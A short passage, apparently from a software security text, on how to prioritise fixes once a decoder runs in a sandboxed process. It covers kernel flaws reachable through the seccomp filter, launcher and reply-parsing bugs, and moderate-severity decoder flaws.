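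Some flaws become more serious after the split. Operators of servers without untrusted local users often postpone fixes for kernel flaws that an attacker can exploit only by already running code on the machine. A compromised decoder lets an attacker do that, so the fix is urgent if the seccomp filter permits the affected system call. Flaws in the launcher and in the code that reads replies are also urgent. A decoder flaw with a score of 6.5 can wait a little longer, but it still needs a fix, because an attacker who knows of a kernel flaw may need only a decoder flaw to exploit it.
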